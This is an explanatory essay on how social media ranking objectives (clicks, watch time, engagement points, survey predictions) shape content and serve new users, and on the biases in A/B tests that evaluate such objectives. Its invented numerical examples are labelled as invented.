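Two other models suggest that quality depends heavily on how the platform chooses what to show. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), quality collapses if the platform matches items to viewers' interests and ignores quality, but creators make an effort if items must reach a minimum quality to be shown. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers a platform that tries each new video on a few viewers and promotes those that do well. If the supply of new videos triples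 and all the extra videos are mass-produced to be just good enough to pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top group. A minimum standard therefore helps only if creators have to make something good to meet it.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube creators also responded first to clicks and then to watch time when the company switched metrics. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, recalled the problem with clicks in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click through several videos of people just talking about it, and the system counted every click as a success.

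On 15 March 2012 YouTube began ranking recommendations by watch time, and daily views fell by about 20%. Creators called to ask what had broken. Goodrow recalled one who had quit his job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. He also told Businessworld that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear. Softpedia reported at the time that average viewing time per video had risen from 2.96 minutes to 3.95 in a year, but that total viewing time had fallen. YouTube said total viewing time rose immediately.

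Creators soon tried to exploit the new metric. In August 2012, YouTube warned that some were making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. It said neither would work, because the system rewarded videos for prolonging the whole visit.

Watch time had its own problems. In a 2021 account for YouTube, Goodrow admitted that "not all watchtime is equal" and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos. The company noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's homepages in 2015 and began to demote them. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly with surveys. The switch to watch time probably made recommendations better for viewers, but the company took about three years to start correcting one of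 the new metric's failures.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In 2017 people on Facebook were commenting, liking and sharing less, so in early 2018 the company introduced a new metric, "meaningful social interactions". Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN Business) that staff put together the first version in just over a month. They drew on experiments and on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful.

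Facebook gave a post 1 point for each like, 5 for each emoji reaction or plain reshare, and 30 for each substantial comment. It then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the person responding was to the person who posted, such as 0.3 for strangers. Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 60 likes and two substantial comments from close friends, with a multiplier of 1. It scores 60 + (2 × 30) = 120 points. A post that insults a football club gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 substantial comments, all from strangers. It scores (10 + 100 + 900) × 0.3 = 303 points.

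The change worked by the company's own measures. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

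Political parties in Europe made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

These are internal findings and complaints, and the people complaining had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would rather blame an algorithm for it. But publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists agreed that it existed. That is good evidence that the weights changed what people posted, though it doesn't show by how much.

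Facebook had tested the metric three times on some of its users before launch. These tests could measure how people reacted to existing posts, but probably not how publishers would react to the new weights, because a publisher has little reason to change its posts for a small part of its audience.

### When companies correct the weights

Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that both companies noticed these problems and changed their systems, and that such changes need not reduce engagement. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, from five times that of a like in 2017 to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. Goodrow says that demoting tabloid videos on YouTube raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

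The Cato Institute points out that people used the "love" reaction 25 to 30 times as often as the angry one, so "love" had far more influence on what Facebook promoted overall. This is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. But angry reactions were concentrated on low-quality news and misinformation, so their weight could still greatly affect the promotion of those posts.

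To correct a metric, however, a company needs some evidence of value besides the metric it is maximising. YouTube found the problem with clicks by checking whether people stayed to watch, which click counts could not show. Facebook found the problem with its own metric through surveys, complaints and studies of what was spreading.

A company must also be willing to act on that evidence. In April 2020 Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company had already removed it for civic and health posts, where early tests showed that this reduced false content. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but according to a staff memo he said: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was Facebook's metric). A change meant to correct the metric's effects could therefore be rejected because it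 lowered the metric. YouTube had accepted a large fall in views, but longer viewing also gave it more chances to show advertisements.

Correction also takes time. Staff warned early that extra weight for emoji reactions could encourage clickbait and abuse, but the angry reaction kept some weight for three years. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance how far a proxy can be optimised before it causes harm. They are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI, and a platform can at least raise a weight gradually and watch the effects. But if the harm comes from creators who take months to adapt, a gradual increase may look safe until they do.

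Whether a company corrects a metric that fails newcomers depends most on whether it looks at their results separately. In 2018, Facebook's metric was good for most of its measures worldwide, but in April staff found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would put less emphasis on the metric and show more video. It could do this because it had broken down its results by country and device. If newcomers are a small share of users, an objective that fails them could look like a success in every company-wide average.

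## Whether asking people gives an objective that carries over

Facebook learned that its points system had gone wrong partly by asking users about their feeds. A company can also put such answers into the objective, so that the ranker favours posts people say they value. Critics who blame engagement expect this to fix most of the problem for new and existing users. Sceptics expect any signal to become unreliable once a company maximises it. They also point out that most respondents have used the feed for some time, so their answers may reflect tastes and habits they acquired from it.

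### From a few answers to every score

A platform can't ask about every video, so it asks about a small sample and predicts the rest. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, explain how TikTok does this. The app occasionally asks a viewer whether she liked a recent video, or whether it was suitable for TikTok. A model learns from the replies to predict how any user would answer about any video. TikTok adds these predictions to the score that orders the feed:

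score = (weight of answer 1 × probability of answer 1) + (weight of answer 2 × probability of answer 2) + … + score from likes, follows and other actions

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. Engineers correct for this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by that person's estimated chance of answering. In an invented example, a platform surveys 1,000 regular users and 1,000 newcomers. Of the regulars, 40 answer and 32 are satisfied. Of the newcomers, 10 answer and 5 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. With weights of 25 for regulars and 100 for newcomers, the rate is (32 × 25 + 5 × 100)/2,000 = 65%.

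This correction assumes that the ten newcomers who answered resemble the 990 who didn't. It also makes each of the ten count for a hundred people, so one careless tap would move the result by five points. Yu and colleagues say they have not yet solved the problem of random answering. Their weighting did improve predictions for people who seldom answer, but they could check this only against the answers those people eventually gave.

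Even good models that predict survey answers are often wrong about individuals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys in this way. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which is low but still useful for ranking. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would get real answers about 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 if predictions were perfect. If the correlation were only 0.1 for newcomers, their gain would be half as large. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users and topics than for others.

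### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day the company asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It used the answers to check its older rules for inferring people's interests, and then to train a model to replace them.

| | Older rules | Survey model |
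|---|---|---|
| Precision: how many of the videos it marked as a match really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: how many of the real matches it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: how many of all its judgements were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

People disagreed slightly more than half the time when the older rules identified something as their interest. The new model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks as matches.

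Meta modestly boosted videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. People also saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, which should help newcomers with unusual tastes.

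Meta evaluated the model by its own metrics, including survey ratings, which the model was designed to raise, and engagement, which critics distrust. Still, the ratings came from real viewers and could easily have stayed flat if the model had learned nothing useful. The results are fairly good evidence that people saw more videos they considered relevant, though a video can match someone's interests and still waste their time.

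The benefit for newcomers is less certain. Meta says it still has to improve how it serves people with sparse histories. One likely reason is that the survey model uses the main ranker's predictions as inputs, including predictions of what the viewer will do. In effect, the survey answers determine how much each predicted action counts, which employees would otherwise decide by hand. This is a sensible way to set the weights, but the weights mostly reflect what an action means for established users. As in the cat video example, the survey model could therefore overestimate how much newcomers want more of the videos they finish.

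### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta also asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return to it "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with the one about interests and with "Was this video worth your time?"

The researchers first interviewed eight people, who generally understood the new question to be about future behaviour and could tell it apart from the questions about time and interests. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected 63,708 answers to it in 18 countries, and a similar number for each of the other two. The new question had a correlation of 0.63 with the question about time and 0.58 with the one about interests, so the three overlapped but were not interchangeable. The survey appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped.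 A platform that asks only about videos people have watched for a while gets no answers about the ones they rejected at once.

The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would return the next day. It used 28 days of history, that day's activity, the person's reactions to the video, and traits such as age and time on the platform. They added one survey answer at a time to see whether the predictions improved. The columns headed "separation" show how well the model distinguished people who returned from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

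| | All users: correct forecasts | All users: separation | Little history: correct forecasts | Little history: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the new question clearly improved forecasts of who would return. For people with little history, it improved how well the forecasts separated those who returned from those who didn't by more than twice as much as it did for everyone, although the share of correct forecasts rose by less. Among these people, answering "very likely" raised the forecast chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

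In cold start, a company could learn more from a new user's answer to one question than from everything she has done, because her log is nearly empty and the few actions in it are hard to interpret. The group with little history probably also includes people who joined years ago and rarely engage, and the same reasoning applies to them.

To use the question in a live feed, the researchers trained a simpler model to predict the answer for every user and video. It raised a video's score by a fixed amount if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, and lowered it if the chance was below 0.38:

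reduction = strength × (0.38 − predicted chance)

With a strength of 0.5 (an invented figure), a video with a predicted chance of 0.18 would lose 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1 points. Videos between the two thresholds kept their scores, because the model's predictions for them were too uncertain.

In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the increase. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and presses of "not interested" by 2.6%. The model therefore seems better at removing videos people dislike than at giving them new reasons to return.

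The live test doesn't confirm the finding about people with little history. In the forecasting test, the model used each person's own answer, but the live system had to estimate it, partly from predicted engagement. Those estimates are probably least accurate for the people whose answers would have been most useful. Bakhshi and colleagues report the live results only for all users together.

### Intention or habit

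Surprisingly, answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve the forecasts. People's opinion of a single video may have little effect on whether they open the app the next day. Or next-day return may be a poor measure of whether their time was well spent. If so, optimising a ranker for return visits may do little to make it show people things they consider worthwhile.

The question about returning is also about what people expect to do, rather than what they want to do. A smoker who wants to quit would truthfully say that she is very likely to smoke tomorrow. Someone who opens an app every night and regrets it could also answer "very likely", and the company would count that answer in favour of whatever she had just watched.

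The answers might also reveal more about the person than about the video. Suppose Ana uses the app daily and answers "likely" after every video, while Ben is about to delete it and answers "unlikely" after every video. Their answers perfectly predict who will return, but don't help choose a video for either of them. This could explain part of the larger improvement for people with little history, since the company knows least about their habits and so learns most from their answers. The fall in complaints is evidence that the live model did distinguish between videos, but the forecasting test can't show how much of its success came from this.

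Other evidence on return visits has the same ambiguity. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people come back sooner after longer sessions, typically by about 2.2 hours when the cutoff between short and long is 5 minutes, and 2.7 hours when it is 20 minutes. A good session may make people want another, but people with a strong habit or plenty of free time would also have long sessions and short gaps between them, even if the sessions had no effect on their return.

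Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who helped write the workshop paper, repeats the engineers' argument for retention in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. But he is talking about people who return over months or years, so his argument supports measuring retention over months. A visit the next day is much easier to produce by habit or with a notification. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the researchers attributed 31% of people's use to self-control problems, and much of that use would count as successful retention.

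Bakhshi and colleagues wrote in a 2025 draft that their method enabled a focus on long-term value. They are more careful in the published version, where they say that next-day forecasts and a 14-day test do not establish longer-run value to users.

### What longer tests have found

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues reported that several platforms had found at least one survey model linked to long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies have since published some. TikTok found that an improved survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-day test at Kuaishou in which the main retention measure rose by about 0.04%, satisfied answers by 0.5–0.9%, and watch time by about 0.5%. The researchers take the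 extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value", but a one-week test is weak evidence for that.

These gains are tiny, but short tests may understate them. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their paper, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, reports that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, a 14-day test captures only about 28% of it, and a seven-day test about 15%. The 0.03% rise in visits could then grow to about 0.1%.

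The experts also agreed that effects seldom change direction over time, but they named quality signals as an exception. A quality signal is a score that a post gets whoever is viewing it, for example for being clickbait or spam. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A company that ended the experiment after a month would have concluded that its quality signals were bad for business.

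Quality signals are particularly useful for newcomers because they require no personal history. A ranker can demote spam for someone who joined a minute ago. Cunningham and colleagues also report that posts tend to be better when people who usually disagree respond well to them, and a company can identify these posts before a newcomer arrives. But someone has to decide what counts as quality, and a company's general standard can't identify the gardening videos that suit a particular person.

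People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", so a company decides which of its users' opinions to collect when it chooses a survey question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second wording because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. In a 15-day test on political posts, Facebook used predicted answers to a different question, whether a post was worth the reader's time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A survey can therefore improve a feed in ways that users didn't directly ask for.

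None of this refutes the sceptics' claim that any signal fails once it becomes a target. The companies mostly used predicted answers to adjust a score that still depended heavily on engagement. The results on heavy-tailed errors suggest that a proxy can work well as a small correction but fail when a company selects strongly for it. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this could happen with retention. A company notices that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day sixty well.

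### How little newcomers contribute

The sceptics' worry about established users is easier to check. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou attaches a question to about 0.5% of video views and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. A newcomer who watches 100 videos a day would take more than three months on average to give her first answer. If the company questioned newcomers ten times as often and they responded at the same rate, the first answer would still take over ten days on average.

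During those days, the model has to predict her answers from other people's. In another invented example, a model learns about videos full of in-jokes from 950 established users, 70% of whom say the videos match their interests, and 50 newcomers, of whom only 20% do. The overall figure is (665 + 10)/1,000 = 67.5%, so a model that doesn't distinguish between the groups will show newcomers plenty of in-jokes. Weighting for non-response won't correct this if newcomers are 5% of the audience. The model would have to account for how long each person has been a user, and learn what newcomers want from just 50 answers.

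The established users in this example are right about what they like. They may have come to enjoy the jokes by seeing them every day, and some newcomers would too. But the established users' answers describe what people want after a year with the feed, and people who disliked it enough to leave aren't there to answer. Better questions can't remove this bias, so a company would need more answers from people in their first days with the feed.

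### Letting users choose the values

A recommender system could also ask new users a few general questions at the start, which would take less time than having them rate videos one by one. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025, *Alexandria*) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values they pick from a library of 78. Users choose from a first set of five when they install it, and can later promote or demote others.

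The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists. They dropped those a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts. A language model labels each post as expressing a value strongly, weakly or not at all. Its labels for whether a value was present matched human raters' labels 81% of the time, and agreement ranged from 69% to 100% depending on the value.

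In an experiment with 257 people, those who had the whole library could describe what they wanted more precisely than those who had only one of the original lists. This is good evidence that a short list leaves out things people care about, but weaker evidence that the reordered feeds were better for them. Participants were also reordering their existing X feeds, so X's ranker had already chosen the posts.

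*Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a feed from a user's description of what she wants, so people may soon not need to choose from a menu. A new user could use it before she has clicked on anything.

Few people use ranking controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any apart from following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Controls that appear on every post have been more useful. When Facebook added to its ranking a signal for clicks on the "X" that removes a post, along with similar signals, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%.

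Most newcomers will therefore get the company's default feed. Asking about values during sign-up would reach many people who never open a settings page, and one platform got users to use its controls as much as ten times more through prompts and similar changes. But people who haven't seen the feed yet may not know what they want from it, so the company would have to ask them again after they have seen it.

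## How to test an objective on people it has not yet shaped

A company usually decides whether to adopt a new objective by running an A/B test for a week or two. The test assigns people to two groups at random, so a difference between them should be due to the ranker. But everyone in the test already uses the platform, and its earlier rankers have influenced who stayed. Even if the result is accurate for those people during the test, it may be wrong for people who join later.

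### A test that gets the long run backwards

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows how this can happen even if nobody's tastes ever change. In Ma's model, people keep joining and leaving a platform. The ranker serves half of the newcomers well, with a recommendation quality of 0.75, and half badly, with a quality of 0.25. Quality stands for something like the share of recommended videos that a person watches. Half of each group are also restless, for reasons the ranker can't see, such as their personality or job. In each period, which we can call a month, a user's chance of leaving is:

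chance of leaving = (1 − quality) × restlessness

Restlessness is 0.75 for restless people and 0.25 for settled ones. A settled user whom the ranker serves well therefore has a 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% chance of leaving each month. If 250 such people join every month, their number grows until 250 leave every month, which happens when there are 250 / 0.0625 = 4,000 of them.

A developer then builds a new ranker that raises quality from 0.25 to 0.4375 for the people the old one served badly, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.703 for the others. The table shows what happens to each type if 1,000 people join each month.

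| Type of user | Join each month | Chance of leaving, old ranker | Number of users, old ranker | Chance of leaving, new ranker | Eventual number, new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served, settled | 250 | 6.25% | 4,000 | 7.4% | 3,368 |
| Well served, restless | 250 | 18.75% | 1,333 | 22.3% | 1,123 |
| Badly served, settled | 250 | 18.75% | 1,333 | 14.1% | 1,778 |
| Badly served, restless | 250 | 56.25% | 444 | 42.2% | 593 |
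| Total | 1,000 | | 7,111 | | 6,862 |

The developer tests the new ranker for one month on existing users, three-quarters of whom are well served. Average quality rises from 0.625 to (0.75 × 0.703) + (0.25 × 0.4375) = 0.637. If everyone had the new ranker that month, 969 people would leave instead of 1,000, reducing the share leaving from 14.1% to 13.6%.

After the new objective replaces the old one, the mix of users slowly changes. The population eventually falls from 7,111 to 6,862, and average quality settles at ((4,491 × 0.703) + (2,370 × 0.4375)) / 6,862 = 0.611, which is lower than before the change.

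In the first month, the new ranker keeps 125 people who would have left and loses 94 who would have stayed. But the people it keeps tend to leave fairly soon, while many of those it loses would have stayed for more than a year. The population stays above its old level until the seventh month, so even a six-month trial would look like a success.

Testing the new ranker only on newcomers would not reveal the problem any sooner. By the same formulas, it keeps more of each month's newcomers than the old ranker for their first eight months, and fewer from the ninth. Their average stay falls from 7.11 months to 6.86.

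Ma has no data from a real platform, and the reversal requires an unusual trade-off. The proportional gain for badly served users must be more than nine times the proportional loss for the others (in this example it is twelve times). The new ranker isn't clearly worse for people, since half of all newcomers get much better recommendations. The example is still a good reason not to treat a short-term rise in retention as proof of a long-term one.

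### Who turns up in a short test

Someone has to open the app to be in a test, so short tests contain too many frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the audience.

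A one-week test would include nearly everyone in this example, but many real users visit far less often. Someone who opens an app one day in thirty has a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues show that the bias is usually inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length halves it.

This pattern allows a correction:

corrected effect = (days × effect over all days) − ((days − 1) × effect with one day left out)

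Suppose a ten-day test finds that a change adds 5.9 minutes of use, and that leaving out a day typically raises this figure to 6. The corrected effect is (10 × 5.9) − (9 × 6) = 5 minutes. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the uncorrected estimates were too high by 0.022 on average and the corrected ones too low by 0.002. However, the correction assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit, and companies often design new rankers to affect this. It also can't account for people who have yet to join.

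The bias matters most if heavy users want something different from everyone else, and a 2026 poll suggests that they do. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A short test of algorithmic ranking would therefore give extra weight to the people most likely to want it.

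Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, a newcomer who dislikes ranking might come to like it. But people who already like ranked feeds may use them more, in which case the newcomer might leave. Age could also explain part of the difference between frequent and infrequent users. Sky TG24 notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, and YouGov reports elsewhere that heavy users tend to be younger. A single poll can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had used a ranked feed for a while.

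### When both groups train the same system

An A/B test also assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Tests of rankers often break this assumption because the company retrains both rankers on the same pool of data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

A test can underestimate the benefit of a new ranker if the old and new rankers learn from the same data. Suppose the new ranker shows people more untested videos to find out which are good. Its users sit through the dull ones, and the old ranker uses their clicks to improve its own recommendations. In an invented example, people would click on 12 videos a day if everyone had the new ranker and 10 if everyone had the old one. When each ranker serves half the audience and they share data, the new ranker's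 users click on 11.5 because fewer people are trying out videos, and the old ranker's users click on 11 because they benefit from the other group's clicks. The test therefore measures a gain of 0.5 instead of 2.

Brennan and colleagues found this bias in simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items. At worst, it made an algorithm's users appear to take up recommendations almost ten times as often as they would have without the shared data. They also found signs of it in a large commercial recommender system that had promoted recent content in a quarter of countries. Users elsewhere also watched more of this content during the test if people in their country watched much the same things as people in the chosen countries. This fits the theory, but similar countries might have followed similar trends anyway, and the researchers don't treat it as rigorous proof.

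They compare three remedies, each of which has a cost.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train each ranker only on its own group's data | Both rankers have less data than they would after a launch, and one may suffer more than the other |
| Divide the items between the groups as well as the users | Each ranker has even less data and fewer items to recommend |
| Assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries | The results are less precise, and some data still passes between clusters |

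Shared data probably distorts test results most for newcomers, because their first recommendations depend almost entirely on other people's behaviour. If a company gives a new ranker only to newcomers, the newcomers' feeds will still benefit from data from users of the old ranker. The system would no longer collect that data after a full launch.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Even a test without these biases can't separate a system's immediate effect on people's behaviour from what they have learned over months of using it. Google had to make this distinction for advertisements on its search page. Showing more ads raises clicks at first, but people who see many poor ones may learn to ignore ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe two ways to measure this learning.

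The simpler method adds a "post-period" to an ordinary A/B test. For several months, one group sees the usual page and another sees more advertisements. Google then shows both groups the usual page, so any remaining difference between them must come from their earlier experience. However, Google cannot measure this difference until the test is over.

The other method gives results during the test. Each day, Google picks a new random group of people from those who see the usual page and shows them the extra advertisements for that day only. They see the same page as the long-term group but haven't had months to get used to it. The difference between the two groups shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

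The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Advertisements per page over the past three months | Advertisements per page today | Clicks per 100 advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual page | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Drawn today | 10 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Long-term group, during the test | 15 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Long-term group, in the post-period | 15 | 10 | 2.6 |

The people drawn today click on 15 × 2.8% = 0.42 advertisements per page, which is 40% more than the 0.30 on the usual page. The long-term group clicks on only 15 × 2.4% = 0.36, a gain of 20%. A one-day test would therefore have overestimated the lasting gain by a factor of two. The daily comparison puts the effect of learning at 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4 clicks per 100 advertisements, and the post-period gives the same answer, 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. (Real results would seldom match so neatly.)

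Google used the daily comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of its advertisements. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first, then levelled off, at a similar rate in each case. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that this willingness depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on before. In 2011, Google changed its auction to give more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

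This is strong evidence that people's responses depend on what a system has shown them before. Google evidently trusted the results, since it gave up advertising space because of them. But learning to ignore advertisements is a fairly simple change, and it doesn't show that a feed can alter what people value.

### Slower learners and people who leave

LinkedIn used the daily method to test advertisements in its feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) kept about a million members at each density of advertising and compared them with members who saw that density only occasionally. After about three months, the effects of learning were much smaller than the immediate effects. Daily users adapted quickly and then settled, while less active members changed more gradually but showed the largest long-term effects. If newcomers resemble less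 active members, a test long enough for regular users could be too short for newcomers.

An ordinary test can also provide some evidence of learning if the company counts each user's time from their first exposure to the change. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) explains how Microsoft does this. If the effect seems to shift as people get used to the change, Microsoft usually runs the test for longer.

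All of these methods can mislead if people leave during the test, because they compare only those who are still there. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, describe a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. People click on them at first and later ignore them, while the interruptions drive some users away. The researchers therefore estimate the total for everyone who started:

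future value per user = sum over future days of (clicks per active user × chance of still being active)

The researchers tested their method on simulations based on 14 days of clicks by 41,768 people. On average, clicks rose by 0.32 in the first week of the test, and the estimated long-run effect among people who stayed was only 0.02. Yet total future clicks per user fell by 0.70. They built the departures into the simulation, so the result shows that the method can detect such losses, not that they are common.

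Some companies have run much longer tests. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million Pandora listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a month-long test would have suggested. LinkedIn and Pandora differ greatly in how much learning adds to the immediate effect, so a company can't safely use another platform's figure to adjust its own short tests.

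Since 2013, Facebook has run a holdout in which a random 0.5% of users see almost no advertisements. It assigns people when they sign up, so those in the holdout have never had the ordinary version. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 users inside and outside the holdout, in 13 countries, in 2022. They asked each person whether she would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum, and told her that Facebook might carry out her choice.

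The median price was $31.95 a month for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was probably large enough to detect a difference of $3.18 or more. People with advertisements had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week, so a large difference in time spent went with little or no difference in value. This supports the critics' view that time spent is a poor measure of what users get from a platform.

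There was also no detectable difference between the groups among the newest third of users or the oldest third. But the survey covered only people active in the past month, so it missed anyone the advertisements had already driven away. Both groups also had a ranked feed. The experiment is therefore more useful as a model of how to run a holdout than as evidence about ranking. A company could assign newcomers to different ranking objectives in the same way.

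### Separating the person from the profile

Google's post-period works because both groups get the same treatment once it begins. In a recommender system, giving two groups the same ranker doesn't give them the same feed, because the ranker still uses each person's history. A difference between the groups in the post-period could mean that the people have changed, their stored profiles have changed, or they now follow different accounts. The daily comparison has the same problem, because the old ranker helped produce the profiles of the people drawn each day.

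A company could separate these effects by also resetting some of the profiles. None of the studies described here used this design, which is an inference from Google's methods and from the experiment in which TipTop replaced users' profiles with random numbers.

The company would randomly assign people to an old ranker or a new one for three months. It would then put everyone on the old ranker and reset the stored profiles of a random half of each group, so that the ranker treated those people as new users. In the first session after that, it would leave out posts from accounts people follow, so that differences in whom they follow had no effect. The table shows invented results for a new ranker that promotes cookery.

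| Cookery videos finished in the first session | Profile kept | Profile reset |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranker for three months | 4 | 3 |
| New ranker for three months | 9 | 5 |
| Difference | 5 | 2 |

People with reset profiles all get the same kind of starter feed, so the difference of 2 comes from the people themselves. Those who had the new ranker have become more interested in cookery, or at least more used to watching it. Among people who kept their profiles, the difference is 5, so the profiles account for the other 3. Part of that 3 also depends on the person, because someone who has come to like cookery will finish more of the cookery videos recommended from her profile.

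If the difference among people with reset profiles were zero, the new ranker would have changed its records but not its users' behaviour. Newcomers, who have no records, might then behave much as existing users would after a reset. A large difference would mean that existing users had learned something newcomers have not. Neither result would show whether the change was good for users, so the company should also ask people in all four groups which videos they were glad to have watched.

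The company would have to measure the difference quickly, because a ranker starts to rebuild a profile from a person's first few actions. Someone who now likes cookery would soon have a cookery profile again. The test would also need about four times as many people to estimate the profiles' contribution as it would to estimate a simple difference between two groups with the same precision. It would give some users a worse feed, though the company could store their profiles and restore them after one session.

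### Six tests, roughly from cheapest to slowest

A company that wants to know whether its objective will serve new users can start with the data it already has, then run slower tests if the results justify them.

| Test | What would count against the objective | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out users in old logs | High scores go with good survey answers less often for people with little history | Computing time | How the feed will affect people later |
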